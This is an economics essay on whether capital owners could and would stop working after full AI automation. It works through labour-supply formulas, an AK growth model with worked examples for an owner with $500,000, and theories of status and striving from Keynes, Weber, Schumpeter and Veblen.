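# Living off capital after AI automation, and whether wealthy people stop working

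## Capital income, wages and the decision to work

Most adults live mainly on pay, but a smaller number live mainly on capital income, such as dividends, rent, interest and business profits. This is income from capital, which economists define as productive assets that someone can own, such as machines, buildings, software and shares in the firms that hold them. A person who lives mainly on capital income and does not work for pay is a rentier. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots came to do all productive work, the owners of capital might all be able to live this way, but economists and technologists disagree about whether they would.

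An engineer with $2 million in shares that yield 5% a year receives $100,000 a year, and she can spend all of it without reducing her holding. The 5% is a real return, which is an asset's annual yield as a percentage of its value, after inflation and wear. If software and robots could do all her work for less money, the pay she is offered would fall, but her shares, which are claims on firms that own the robots, might pay more. The questions are whether she could stop working, whether she would, and whether the economy's output would change if she and every other owner stopped.

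Whether owners could stop working, whether they would, and whether it would matter are separate questions. Owners could stop if their returns were large and safe enough. Their choice would depend on what they want from work and from wealth, and some founders who could have retired decades ago still run their companies. Their stopping would matter only if production still needed something they do.

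In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are confident that people could live off capital after full automation. They point out that wages are only one source of income, and they expect that even a small amount of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. Their company works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in this optimistic prediction. Even if they are right, people might choose to keep working.

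### Why so much income still goes to workers

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for human work, and the rest is the capital share. In the United States, the labour share was 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure in a series that starts in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, gives 65% for the early 1950s. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy. That share was 49.6% in the same quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

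Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. According to the Bureau's figures, hourly compensation in nonfarm businesses rose 1.0% after inflation in the year to that quarter, while output per hour rose 2.1%. Workers earned more per hour, but owners' income grew faster. A person deciding whether to take a job cares about the wage on offer, and the labour share is a poor guide to it.

The labour share has stayed surprisingly high through two centuries of building machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel put the historical capital share in developed countries at between 20% and 40%. They explain this with the example of a third hammer, which is of little use to someone with two hands. As owners accumulate capital, each further machine adds less to output and earns a lower return, while each hour of work becomes more valuable because workers have more equipment.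 They argue that the drop in returns outweighs the growth in the number of machines, so accumulation by itself tends to lower capital's share.

Trammell and Patel take the more usual view that capital does not readily replace labour. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found the same, and the finding was very robust for the United States. The economist Thomas Piketty has argued instead that capital has substituted easily for labour for centuries, but I think Trammell and Patel have the stronger case.

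Full automation means that machines can do every productive task that people do, so production no longer needs human labour. Because robots would not need workers to operate them, the thousandth robot can be about as useful as the hundredth. Returns therefore need not collapse as robots multiply, and the share of income going to their owners can climb towards 100%. One possible exception is the human-intrinsic good, whose value depends on a person having provided it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, where employing human performers is part of what it means to put one on. Demand for such goods could keep some people in paid work however good the robots became.

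The effect on wages is harder to predict. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) starts from the standard result that in a competitive market the wage equals labour's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of work. Machines that can replace any worker act like an enormous increase in the supply of labour. If factories, land or energy do not grow as fast, each additional worker adds less and the wage falls. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages dropping below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, though he also thinks faster innovation could raise wages for many years first. Under Trammell and Patel's definition of full automation, people may still work, possibly for very high pay.

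### The choice between work and free time

The standard model treats work as a trade, in which a person gives up free time to get the things that money buys. Give her one unit of time, say all her waking hours in a year. Let *w* be what she would earn by working every one of those hours, and *h* the fraction she actually works. Let *y* be her unearned income, which she receives whether or not she works; it includes capital income, prizes and government transfers. She spends everything she gets, so her consumption is *wh* + *y*, and she chooses *h* to maximise

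ln(*wh* + *y*) + *b* ln(1 − *h*)

The number *b* measures how much she values free time relative to consumption. The logarithms imply diminishing returns, so another $10,000 matters far more to someone who spends $20,000 a year than to someone who spends $2 million.

At the best choice of *h*, a little more work would add exactly as much satisfaction through consumption as it would cost in lost free time:

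*w*/(*wh* + *y*) = *b*/(1 − *h*)

Cross-multiplying gives *w*(1 − *h*) = *b*(*wh* + *y*), and solving for *h* gives

*h* = (1 − *b*·*y*/*w*)/(1 + *b*)

Hours reach zero when *y* = *w*/*b*. For any higher *y* the formula gives negative hours, so the person does no paid work.

If *b* = 1, she works half her time when she has no unearned income, a quarter when *y* is half of *w*, and not at all when *y* equals *w*. The engineer's shares bring in $100,000. If her *w* is $300,000, or about $51 for each of some 5,800 waking hours a year, she works a third of her time, roughly an ordinary full-time job.

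| Pay for working all hours (*w*) | Unearned income (*y*) | Share of time worked (*h*) | Earnings | Total to spend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300,000 | $0 | 1/2 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | 1/3 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $300,000 | $150,000 | 1/4 | $75,000 | $225,000 |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | 0 | $0 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 1/4 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 | $0 | $100,000 |

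She would stop paid work if her capital income rose enough or her potential pay fell enough. Her capital income would have to reach $300,000, which takes $6 million at a 5% return or her current $2 million at 15%. Alternatively, her capital income could stay the same while automation cut her potential pay by two-thirds, to about $17 an hour. She would then stop work with half as much to spend as before. Even if all owners left their jobs, they would not necessarily be richer.

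The wage route is open only to people who own something. With *y* = 0 the formula gives *h* = 1/(1 + *b*) at any wage, so a person with no capital and *b* = 1 works half her time at $50 an hour and half her time at 50 cents. (The model has no minimum that she needs in order to eat, which is a serious omission if wages fall as far as Barnett thinks they might.)

A change in unearned income affects the decision to work in one way, but a wage change has two opposing effects. CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, a unit of an online economics textbook, illustrates this with a student who has a 70-day summer break, can earn $90 a day and plans to work 36 days. If she receives a gift of $1,000, she works about 31 days instead. This is the income effect, the change in how much a person works when unearned income rises and the wage stays the same. If her wage rises to $130 a day instead, she is richer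 and would like more free time, but each free day now costs her $130 in lost pay. The effect of that higher cost, called the substitution effect, is stronger in this example, and she works 40 days. When a wage falls, the substitution effect favours stopping work because free time costs less, while the income effect favours continuing because the worker is poorer. A wage cut barely reduces the total income of someone who lives mostly on dividends, so for her the substitution effect is stronger and favours stopping.

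The size of the income effect is an empirical question. CORE Econ also describes a second student, with different tastes, who works as much after receiving the $1,000 as before. Economists often express the response as the marginal propensity to earn, which is the change in yearly earnings for each extra dollar of yearly unearned income. In the logarithmic model it is −*b*/(1 + *b*) for anyone still working, so with *b* = 1 earnings fall by 50 cents for each extra dollar.

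Extra unearned income always reduces hours of work, with or without the logarithms, if people want more of both consumption and free time as they get richer. Neri derives this in *Labor & Personnel Economics*, a set of lecture slides, and shows that the extra income can push a person out of the labour force altogether. The logarithms matter when wages and capital income rise together, as they might if automation made everyone more productive for a while. In the logarithmic version, hours depend only on the ratio *y*/*w*, so a tenfold rise in both leaves hours unchanged.

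*Labor Supply* (Heckman, 2023) uses a more general form, in which the lowest wage that would draw a person into work (the reservation wage) is *b*·*y*^(1 − α). The parameter α, which must be below 1, sets how quickly the value of extra consumption fades, and α = 0 is the logarithmic case. If α = −1, the value fades faster. With *b* = 1, a person with *y* = 0.5 and *w* = 1 then has a reservation wage of 0.25, so she works. If *y* and *w* both rise tenfold, her reservation wage is 25 and her wage offer is 10, so she stops. With α above zero, the same tenfold rise would make her more inclined to work. If full automation brought both very high wages and very high returns, people's decisions to work would depend heavily on α.

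Heckman also lets *b* differ from person to person, so people stop working at different levels of unearned income. In the logarithmic case, when unearned income equals *w*, only people with a *b* of 1 or more have stopped. When it is ten times *w*, only those with a *b* below 0.1 still work. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) finds that, for society as a whole, it is best to phase out work as labour loses value, starting with the people who are least productive and least satisfied in their jobs.

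### Motives outside the formula

The basic model treats work only as a loss of free time, rewarded only by money to spend. Korinek and Juelfs note that people could keep working for the structure, purpose and meaning it gives them. The model also leaves out status. CORE Econ suggests that a "Veblen effect", in which people work more to keep up with the consumption of richer people, could explain why hours are longer in countries where the richest receive a high share of income. Another omission is the power over other people that comes from running a large firm but not from collecting dividends.

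A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Add a term *m*·*h*, where *m* is the satisfaction she gets from work itself, whatever its source. She now does at least some work as long as

*w*/*y* + *m* > *b*

As her capital income grows, *w*/*y* shrinks towards zero and pay eventually stops affecting her decision. Her choice then depends on whether *m* is bigger than *b*, that is, whether her first hour of work is worth more to her than the free hour it replaces. If it is, she will keep working however wealthy she becomes; otherwise she will stop once she is wealthy enough. People who expect the rich to retire and people who expect them to keep working can therefore agree on everything in the table above but disagree about *m*.

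### Working, managing and saving

A person who gives up paid work can still manage assets and save. Working means spending time and effort to produce something, normally for pay. Managing assets means deciding what to own, how to vote the shares and whom to trust with the money. Saving means adding unspent income to one's capital. The engineer could quit her job and spend her time choosing stocks. She could also put everything in an index fund, manage nothing, and still save.

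Suppose she does the latter and spends $60,000 of her $100,000 return in the first year. Her capital grows by 2% that year, and if she keeps spending the same proportion of her wealth, it reaches about $3.6 million after 30 years. A neighbour who also starts with $2 million but spends all the returns still has $2 million, and neither of them has done any paid work. The model above cannot represent this difference because the person in it spends everything within a single period.

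Trammell and Patel's argument about inequality relies on the same separation. They argue that in an economy where almost all income comes from investments and the best AI advisers make every investment decision, people who persistently save more than others will still pull further ahead in wealth. Owners could keep accumulating wealth just as fast without working or managing anything.

Working and managing are harder to tell apart. A founder who runs her company for a token salary works full time, but nearly all of her reward comes from dividends and a rising share price, so she would look like a rentier from income figures alone. If she hires a chief executive to replace her and keeps her shares, her income may hardly change, but the firm loses her labour.

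## The case that owners could live on their returns and stop working

The best-known forecast of a life with little work is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. He predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a hundred years, and that a fifteen-hour week would then satisfy most people's wish to work. Keynes first gave the essay as a talk in 1928 and published it during a slump.

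Later writers go further and expect machines to do all productive work, so that people would live on capital income or government payments and would not need wages. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued this since 2001, and Barnett and colleagues made the case again in 2025. They say much more about owners' wealth than about what owners would do, so a reader could accept all their financial claims and still doubt that many owners would retire.

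### Keynes's forecast

Keynes's optimism about income rested on technical progress and compound interest. Britain's foreign investments in 1930 were worth about £4 billion and yielded about 6.5% a year. Their owners brought half of that income home to spend and reinvested the rest abroad, so their capital grew by about 3.25% a year. Keynes traced the whole sum to about £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth invested in 1580 from her share of the treasure Francis Drake seized from Spain. (At 3.25% for 350 years, £40,000 grows to about £2.9 billion, not £4 billion.) On this account, British investors spent half their returns for centuries and still became tens of thousands of times richer.

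His forecast for living standards looks accurate. A four- to eightfold rise over a century requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, estimate that technology has raised what each worker can produce by about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, living standards rise about sevenfold in a century. His forecast about leisure was very wrong, as Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* points out.

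Keynes's theory of why people would work less divides human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He thought a rich society could meet everyone's absolute needs fairly soon and that people would then turn to other things. Relative needs might have no limit, because they grow as the general standard rises. His forecast therefore assumes that relative needs would not keep most people working, and he gave little evidence for this.

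As evidence, Keynes pointed to the rich of his own day, whom he called an advance guard for everyone else. He thought most of those with an independent income and no duties had failed disastrously to find a good use for their freedom, but he expected later generations to manage better with practice. He also thought nearly everyone would need some work to be content, and that many people would go on chasing wealth blindly unless they found a substitute, so he did not expect all the rich to stop working.

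His mistake about working hours is weaker evidence than it seems that people would keep working after full automation. Over the past century, wages rose along with living standards, so each hour of leisure cost more in lost pay. If machines did all the work and wages fell far behind capital income, people would mostly lose that reason to work long hours.

### Hanson's retired humans

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that once machines can do every task, most people could no longer live on their wages. But people who own real estate, or businesses that build or supply machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, and interest rates would be similarly high. He expects that any small part of this wealth would be enough for a person to live comfortably.

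Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds machines that can substitute for workers to a standard growth model. With figures Hanson calls conservative, output grows 4.3% a year without such machines. With them, it grows 45% a year and doubles every 18 months, mainly because owners can add machine workers as fast as they need them and computers keep getting cheaper. Income per human can then rise quickly if humans keep a constant share of all capital, but the model does not explain why they would.

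Hanson's *The Age of Em* considers a more extreme world in which the workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. The economy doubles every month, and all humans must retire at once. Humans start out owning all the capital, so their wealth also doubles every month, which turns $1,000 into $4.1 million in a year. Hanson warns that people who own little besides their ability to work could starve. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he advises everyone to hold assets or insurance beforehand.

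"Retirement" is an odd word for this because it suggests a choice. The organiser of a 2009 workshop at which Hanson spoke also used it this way, in Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement* (2009). The article starts from an AI system that can do a person's work and costs $1 million in 2020. By 2040 the price might be $1, so nobody could make a living by working and everyone would need some capital. This does not establish whether people would still want to do something useful, and IEEE Spectrum's article allows that they might work "for other reasons".

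Hanson's formal model even includes one such reason. In a variation on it, a person's satisfaction is the product of three terms:

(consumption)^ξ × *l*^κ × (1 − *l*)^ζ

Here *l* is the fraction of her time that she works, κ is the weight she puts on the fulfilment of working, ζ is the weight on leisure and ξ is the weight on consumption. Once wages are negligible, working more does not raise her consumption, so she only has to balance fulfilment against leisure. At the best choice κ/*l* = ζ/(1 − *l*), which gives

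*l* = κ/(κ + ζ)

If fulfilment has a quarter of the weight of leisure, she works a fifth of her waking time, or about 22 hours a week, for practically nothing. Keynes's fifteen hours would need a weight of about 15%. If κ is zero, she stops. Hanson observes that people would work fewer hours when wages are negligible, but he does not estimate κ, and everything depends on it. (Multiplying the terms also means that nobody with κ above zero ever stops completely, which is a quirk of the formula and tells us little about people.)

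In a review on the economics website Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan noted how little Hanson wrote about the retired humans. He quoted a passage in which they mostly enjoy "a comfortable retirement" on their investments. Hanson answered that very little happens to biological humans in this period. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that they would become fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight, and that he wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have and how their status games would change.

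Caplan and Hanson largely agreed about how humans would support themselves. In a 2011 Econlib post, Caplan summarised their shared view that wages would fall to subsistence level while humans consumed far more than that, because they would own land, capital and robots. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan calls these humans "true rentiers" who contribute nothing to the global economy. Neither offers evidence that the humans would choose to live like that.

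### *Life after work*

Barnett and colleagues make the most optimistic case. They expect full automation to bring trillions of digital workers and robots, perhaps thousands for each person, and they call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying $150,000 to each of roughly 270 million adults would cost about $40 trillion a year, or 14% of an economy ten times the size of America's in 2024.

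These payments would matter most to people who own nothing. Barnett and colleagues expect governments to make them because rich countries have raised public social spending from single digits to between 15% and 35% of output over the past century. They also compare humanity's future with the position of Qatar's citizens, who live well while migrants do most of the work. They expect owners to retire comfortably but give no rate of return, so it is hard to tell how small a holding would be enough.

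Barnett and colleagues' main evidence about behaviour is the history of child labour. Farm families once needed their children's work. As machines raised adults' incomes, parents sent children to school instead, and governments eventually banned most child labour. Barnett and colleagues think the law might one day treat adult work as superfluous or even inhumane. This is a good precedent for work that people do only because they are poor, but it is much less informative about someone who likes running a company. Parents and legislators also made the decision for the children. Barnett and colleagues imagine people studying, playing games, solving puzzles and travelling, but they give no evidence that the owners of large businesses would prefer this. Their essay ends with a recruitment notice for their own automation company.

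According to *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026), the businessman Elon Musk predicted that people would not need to save for retirement in a decade or two, because AI would create such abundance. That could be true if governments or firms gave the abundance away. But it is bad advice for anyone who plans to live on returns, since they need savings to earn any return, however high the rate.

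### Capital that makes more capital

A simple growth model shows why returns could be so high and why they might stay high. Suppose that machines can do everything, including building and repairing machines. Let *K* be the value of all capital, and let each dollar of it produce *A* dollars of output a year. Total output is then

*Y* = *AK*

Owners consume some of this output and turn the rest into new capital. Let *s* be the fraction they save. Every year a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out. The stock therefore changes by *sAK* − *δK* over the year, and dividing by *K* gives its growth rate:

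*g* = *sA* − δ

Output is proportional to capital, so output grows at the same rate. Someone who owns a dollar of capital receives *A* from it and loses δ to wear, so the real return is

*r* = *A* − δ

Neither formula contains *K*. The return is the same whether the world has a million robots or a trillion.

If *A* = 0.20, δ = 0.05 and *s* = 0.85, capital worth $100 produces $20 of output in a year and loses $5 to wear, so its owner earns $15, a return of 15%. Owners as a group consume $3 of the $20 and invest $17. Of this investment, $5 replaces worn-out machines and $12 adds to the stock, so the economy grows by 12% a year and doubles about every six years.

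In an economy that needs labour, by contrast, adding capital alone lowers its return. Suppose that capital earns a third of all income and returns 4% after depreciation, or 9% before it. If owners double the capital while the number of workers and the technology stay the same, output rises by only about 26% in the standard production function. Each dollar of capital then yields 5.7% before depreciation and 0.7% after it. If owners double the capital again, the return after depreciation is negative. The fall could be steeper, because Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labour are, if anything, harder to substitute for each other than this production function assumes. Saving alone cannot make such an economy grow for long, and its owners depend on technology that makes each worker more productive.

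Economists developed the *AK* model to explain why ordinary economies keep growing. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) explains that in the textbook version, returns to capital stay constant because "capital" includes human capital, such as education. Full automation would bring that assumption much closer to being literally true, because robots and software would do what educated people do now.

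Robots still need other equipment, but returns need not diminish if owners invest in both. The IMF (2016) points out that robot shelf stockers make warehouses more useful, so owners build more warehouses, and the extra warehouses keep further robots productive. *K* therefore has to include robots and other equipment. An appendix to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) derives the best split of investment, which is about 70% for AI workers and 30% for everything else, and the two then grow together.

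The appendix describes an economy about the size of America's, with $20 trillion of output, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. On those figures, *A* would be 0.20 if machinery able to replace one worker cost about $270,000, and about 0.65 if it cost $50,000. Wear affects the return just as much, and 5% a year is low for computer chips, so the 15% return is an illustration, not a forecast. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5% after full automation.

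A saving rate of 85% is less strange than it sounds, because it means that owners consume 3% of their wealth each year. In Trammell and Korinek's equation for an investor, someone with logarithmic satisfaction from consumption lets her spending grow at *r* minus her rate of impatience. If she values satisfaction next year about 3% less than the same satisfaction now, her spending grows at 12%, as in the example. Trammell and Korinek add that higher interest rates could either raise or lower saving.

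If owners were less patient, the economy would grow more slowly but the return would not change. Suppose they consumed the whole 15% return on their wealth each year and invested only enough to replace worn-out machines. The saving rate would be 25% and growth would be zero. In this model, all owners could stop working at the same time and live on their returns indefinitely.

People could also keep their jobs. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest version, output is *AK* + *BL*, where machines produce *AK* and *L* workers produce *B* each. The wage stays at *B* however many machines there are. If people and machines each produce half of output at the start, and the stock of machines grows by 12% a year, the workers' share of output falls to about 9% after 20 years without any cut in pay. A worker who owns shares would get less and less of her income from her job, which in the model of hours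 is a reason to stop.

### An owner with $500,000

Suppose a woman owns $500,000 of capital, has no other income and spends $50,000 a year, which she withdraws at the end of each year. All figures are adjusted for inflation, but not for tax or years of poor returns.

At a return of 4% she earns $20,000 in the first year and has to sell $30,000 of her capital to cover the rest of her spending. Each sale leaves her with less capital, so she earns less the next year. After 13 years she has about $1,200 left. Today, $500,000 does not pay for a long retirement at this standard of living.

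At 15% she earns $75,000 in the first year, so she can stop working immediately, spend $50,000 and reinvest $25,000. Her wealth passes $1 million after ten years and $11 million after thirty, and it never runs out.

But her wealth grows by only 5% in the first year while all wealth grows by 12%, so her share of the total shrinks. It keeps shrinking for about 15 years, to 62% of what it was at the start. By then she has $1.67 million, and the $50,000 she spends each year is only 3% of her wealth. After that her wealth grows faster than the economy, and she regains her original share about 41 years from the start. This requires her to keep spending only $50,000 a year, even though the economy has become about a hundred times larger.

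If she instead wants to live as well as other people do, she has to raise her spending by 12% a year to keep pace with the economy. Her returns cover this for six years, and her wealth rises to $591,000. Then her spending overtakes her returns. She runs out of money in the fourteenth year, when she wants to spend $218,000 but has only $108,000 left.

| End of year | Wealth if she always spends $50,000 | Her share of all wealth in that case (start = 100) | Wealth if spending rises 12% a year |
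| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500,000 | 100 | $500,000 |
| 5 | $669,000 | 76 | $591,000 |
| 10 | $1,008,000 | 65 | $457,000 |
| 15 | $1,690,000 | 62 | Nothing |
| 30 | $11,369,000 | 76 | Nothing |

If her spending rises, her money lasts hardly any longer at a 15% return than it did at 4% with fixed spending. Whether she can pay for a fixed standard of living depends only on the return, but keeping her place relative to others depends on the gap between the return and the growth rate, which is only three percentage points here. On $500,000 she could spend $15,000 in the first year and raise that by 12% a year forever, but she would have to live on less than $50,000 a year until the twelfth year.

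She also has less room for mistakes than one might expect from a 15% return. If she spends an extra $200,000 on a boat on the first day, the remaining $300,000 earns $45,000 in the first year. That is slightly less than she spends, and the shortfall grows every year until the money runs out in the seventeenth year. Someone who did this today could go back to work, but Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy a family could almost never recover from spending its fortune, because it would have no useful labour to sell.

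### Keeping up with other owners

The gap between *r* and *g* has a simple interpretation. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

*r* − *g* = (1 − *s*)*A*

which is the fraction of their capital that owners as a group consume each year. Anyone who spends a smaller fraction of her wealth than this moves up, and anyone who spends a larger fraction moves down. If other owners became thriftier and saved 95% of output, her return would still be 15% but the economy would grow by 14%. To spend $50,000 in the first year and keep pace afterwards, she would need $5 million instead of $1.67 million, although her own machines worked just as well as before.

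To compare these sums with today's, suppose an economy that needs labour has a return of 4% and growth of 2%.

| Economy | *r* | *g* | Wealth needed for $50,000 a year for ever | Wealth needed if spending keeps pace with the economy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs labour | 4% | 2% | $1,250,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Capital makes capital | 15% | 12% | $333,000 | $1,667,000 |

Full automation cuts the cost of maintaining today's standard of living forever by almost three-quarters, but it cuts the cost of keeping one's relative position by only a third. Keynes called the first kind of need absolute and the second relative. Hanson, and Barnett and colleagues, make a strong case that modest owners could meet their absolute needs without working, provided that the high returns arrive and reach them. That case has little bearing on relative needs, so an owner who cares a lot about her position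 might sensibly keep working.

Suppose the woman with $500,000 keeps her job and her wages pay for everything, so she can reinvest the full 15% each year. She can quit whenever she likes if she is content with today's standard of living, but if she wants to retire without falling behind, she has to work another 46 years.

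## The case that wealthy people would keep striving

People who have enough to retire may keep working for reasons that have little to do with what their pay will buy. They may see work as a duty, enjoy beating rivals, want a better house than their neighbours have, or like watching their fortune grow. Social theorists have described such motives since the nineteenth century, and economists have used them to explain why Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week did not come true. But nearly all of these writers had in mind an economy in which effort earns money. If machines could do an owner's work better than she can, some of these motives would still keep her busy, while others would lead her to stop working but keep saving.

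### Duty, conquest and the pleasure of building

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), described farm labourers who did less work when employers raised their piece rates. A man paid 1 mark an acre mowed two and a half acres a day. At 1.25 marks an acre he mowed only two, because that still earned him his usual 2.5 marks. Weber called this attitude traditionalism, and he thought most people had always behaved this way.

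Weber contrasted it with the "spirit of capitalism", which treats earning ever more money as an end in itself and frowns on enjoying the proceeds. He traced this spirit to Calvinists and other ascetic Protestants, who saw a worldly occupation as a calling from God. Many took steady success in it as a sign that God had chosen them for salvation. Believers who grew rich could not retire on the money, because the duty to work applied to rich and poor alike, and the main danger of wealth was that it tempted people to rest. Historians have disputed the link to Protestantism ever since, but a sense of duty to work can outlast its original cause. Weber himself thought the religious motive had largely disappeared by 1905 and that competition now forced businesspeople to live as the Puritans had chosen to. An owner who had put everything in an index fund would not face that pressure.

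The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter studied what drives entrepreneurs, by which he meant people who bring in new products and methods. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), he argued that someone who worked only in order to consume would stop once further spending was no longer worth the effort. Entrepreneurs typically stop only when their strength gives out, so he proposed three other motives. They dream of founding a "private kingdom", and usually a dynasty to inherit it. They want to win, and value success more than its fruits, as an athlete does. They also enjoy creating things and getting them done. Schumpeter added that only the first motive really depends on private property. Profit is a convenient measure of success for people who want to win, but he thought a society could find a different one.

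Keynes's teacher, Alfred Marshall, held a similar view. In *Revisiting Keynes*, in which sixteen economists reply to the 1930 essay, Pecchi and Piga quote Marshall's remark that the best businessmen want money chiefly as "the most convincing proof to themselves and others that they have succeeded". They think Keynes would have made a better forecast if he had remembered this.

Two economists in the volume extend the argument beyond entrepreneurs. One of them, Edmund Phelps, argues that people need new problems to solve and new talents to develop, and that a life with almost no work would deprive many of them of both. He adds that as countries grow richer, more people can afford to take stimulating jobs. If he is right, wealth leads people to choose more interesting work.

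Richard Freeman, a labour economist, notes that work provides company and that some 40 to 60% of American workers have dated someone from their office. He also cites surveys in which unemployment reduces people's happiness by more than the loss of income can explain. Those surveys cover people without a job, many of whom wanted one, so they are weaker evidence about someone who resigns with $10 million. Freeman's more useful point is that the first hours of work can be better than leisure even without pay. In the model of hours, this is the case in which the satisfaction of work itself (*m*) exceeds the value of free time (*b*). Freeman doesn't estimate how many people this describes.

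### Status from leisure and status from work

The desire for status may not keep rich people working. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people gain esteem from wealth only if others can see it, and that one of the oldest ways to show it is to avoid useful work. This "conspicuous leisure" was hard to fake because anyone who had to earn a living could not keep it up for long.

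Leisure in Veblen's sense could be strenuous. It meant spending time unproductively, and a gentleman needed lasting evidence that he had done so, because nobody could watch him all day. Dead languages, elaborate manners and a knowledge of racehorses were good evidence because they took years to learn and earned no money. His wife and servants could also be idle on his behalf. Veblen repeated the story of a French king who was fatally burned because he stayed seated in front of a fire while the official whose job was to move his chair was away.

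Veblen thought that spending replaced leisure as a way to show wealth when people moved to cities, where strangers could see someone's clothes but not how she spent her afternoons. He saw no natural end to the underlying rivalry, because however rich a community became, its members could not all be richer than one another.

More than a century later, Silvia Bellezza, Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan tested whether leisure still impresses people, in *Conspicuous Consumption of Time* (2017). In one experiment, participants judged the social standing of a 35-year-old man called Jeff after reading a short description of him. Some read that he worked long hours and his calendar was always full, while the others read that he did not work and had a leisurely lifestyle. Americans gave higher status to the busy Jeff, but Italians gave it to the Jeff who did not work.

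Bellezza and her co-authors also examined why busyness impresses Americans. Participants tended to assume that a busy person was competent and ambitious, and that employers were competing for her scarce time. Busyness impressed people more if they believed that hard work lets anyone rise in society. Small signs of busyness could also impress participants, who thought more highly of a woman wearing a hands-free phone headset than of one wearing headphones for music.

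The experiments measure what people think of a fictional stranger, not whether anyone works longer to gain status. The description of Jeff also doesn't explain why he isn't working at 35. He might have inherited a fortune or lost his job, and Americans and Italians may have assumed different reasons. Still, the reversal between the two countries is hard to reconcile with any claim that working more always brings higher status. What brings status can also change within a country, and *How Busyness Became the New Status Symbol* (Bellezza, 2024) raises the possibility of a "leisure renaissance".

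### Goods that growth cannot make plentiful

The British economist Fred Hirsch made Veblen's idea of endless rivalry more precise in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He distinguished goods that an economy can keep making more of, such as washing machines, from positional goods, which are scarce by nature or by social arrangement, or which get worse as more people use them. Quiet lakeside houses and degrees that few people hold are both positional. If a lake has ten houses and everyone's income doubles, the price of the houses can double and the same ten families can live in them. Another family could move in by working longer, but if all the others also work longer, they will be more tired and no more of them will live on the lake.

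Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, argues in Pecchi and Piga's volume that Keynes defined relative needs far too narrowly, as the wish to feel superior. Frank agrees that few people are conscious of such a wish, but he argues that people judge quality by comparison even when they have no interest in impressing anyone. He describes an acquaintance who had bought a Lexus because he liked its quiet engine and the sound of its doors, and who neither knew nor cared what his neighbours drove. The two agreed that a recent Saab would have astonished drivers in 1935, but it seemed ordinary to someone who had sat in newer cars.

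Small improvements can then absorb almost any amount of money. When Frank was writing, a Porsche 911 Turbo cost over $150,000 and went from zero to sixty miles an hour in 3.9 seconds. Porsche's Carrera GT took two-tenths of a second less and cost almost three times as much. For middle-income families the costly comparison is more often between schools. Parents bid for houses near good ones, and however much they all spend, half the children end up in the worse half of schools. Frank believes leisure is much less sensitive to comparison than most consumption is, so people give up too much of it, as rival countries overspend on weapons. (Other economists have disputed his estimate of the damage, which runs to several hundred billion dollars a year in the United States.)

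In *Why Keynes underestimated consumption and overestimated leisure for the long run*, Becker and Rayo (2008) offer a biological reason why such wants do not run out. They argue that people evolved to judge their circumstances against a reference point, much as the eye registers differences in light better than its absolute level. That reference point rises with a person's own past consumption and with that of their peers. People get used to each purchase and want the next one, so even the needs Keynes called absolute are partly relative. Becker and Rayo also think Keynes overlooked goods that nobody had yet invented, and they expect demand for longer, healthier lives to have no limit.

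Wants of this kind certainly lengthen the working day in the logarithmic model of hours. Give the engineer an extra term, θ ln(*p*/*P*), where *p* is what she spends on positional goods, *P* is what other people spend on average, and θ is how much she cares about the comparison. She then splits her total income between ordinary and positional goods in the ratio 1 to θ. Her best choice of hours is the old formula with *b* replaced by

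*b*/(1 + θ)

If *b* and θ are both 1, a person without capital works two-thirds of her waking time instead of half. When everyone does this, *p* equals *P* and nobody gains any position. Everyone has a third less free time and buys fewer ordinary goods than before.

The engineer, who could earn $300,000 by working every waking hour and has $100,000 of capital income, now works 56% of the time instead of 33%. The capital income at which she would stop working doubles, from $300,000 to $600,000. But if automation cuts her potential pay by 90%, that threshold falls to $60,000, which is below her capital income, so she stops. She still wants the lakeside house as much as before, but her job pays too little to help much in buying it.

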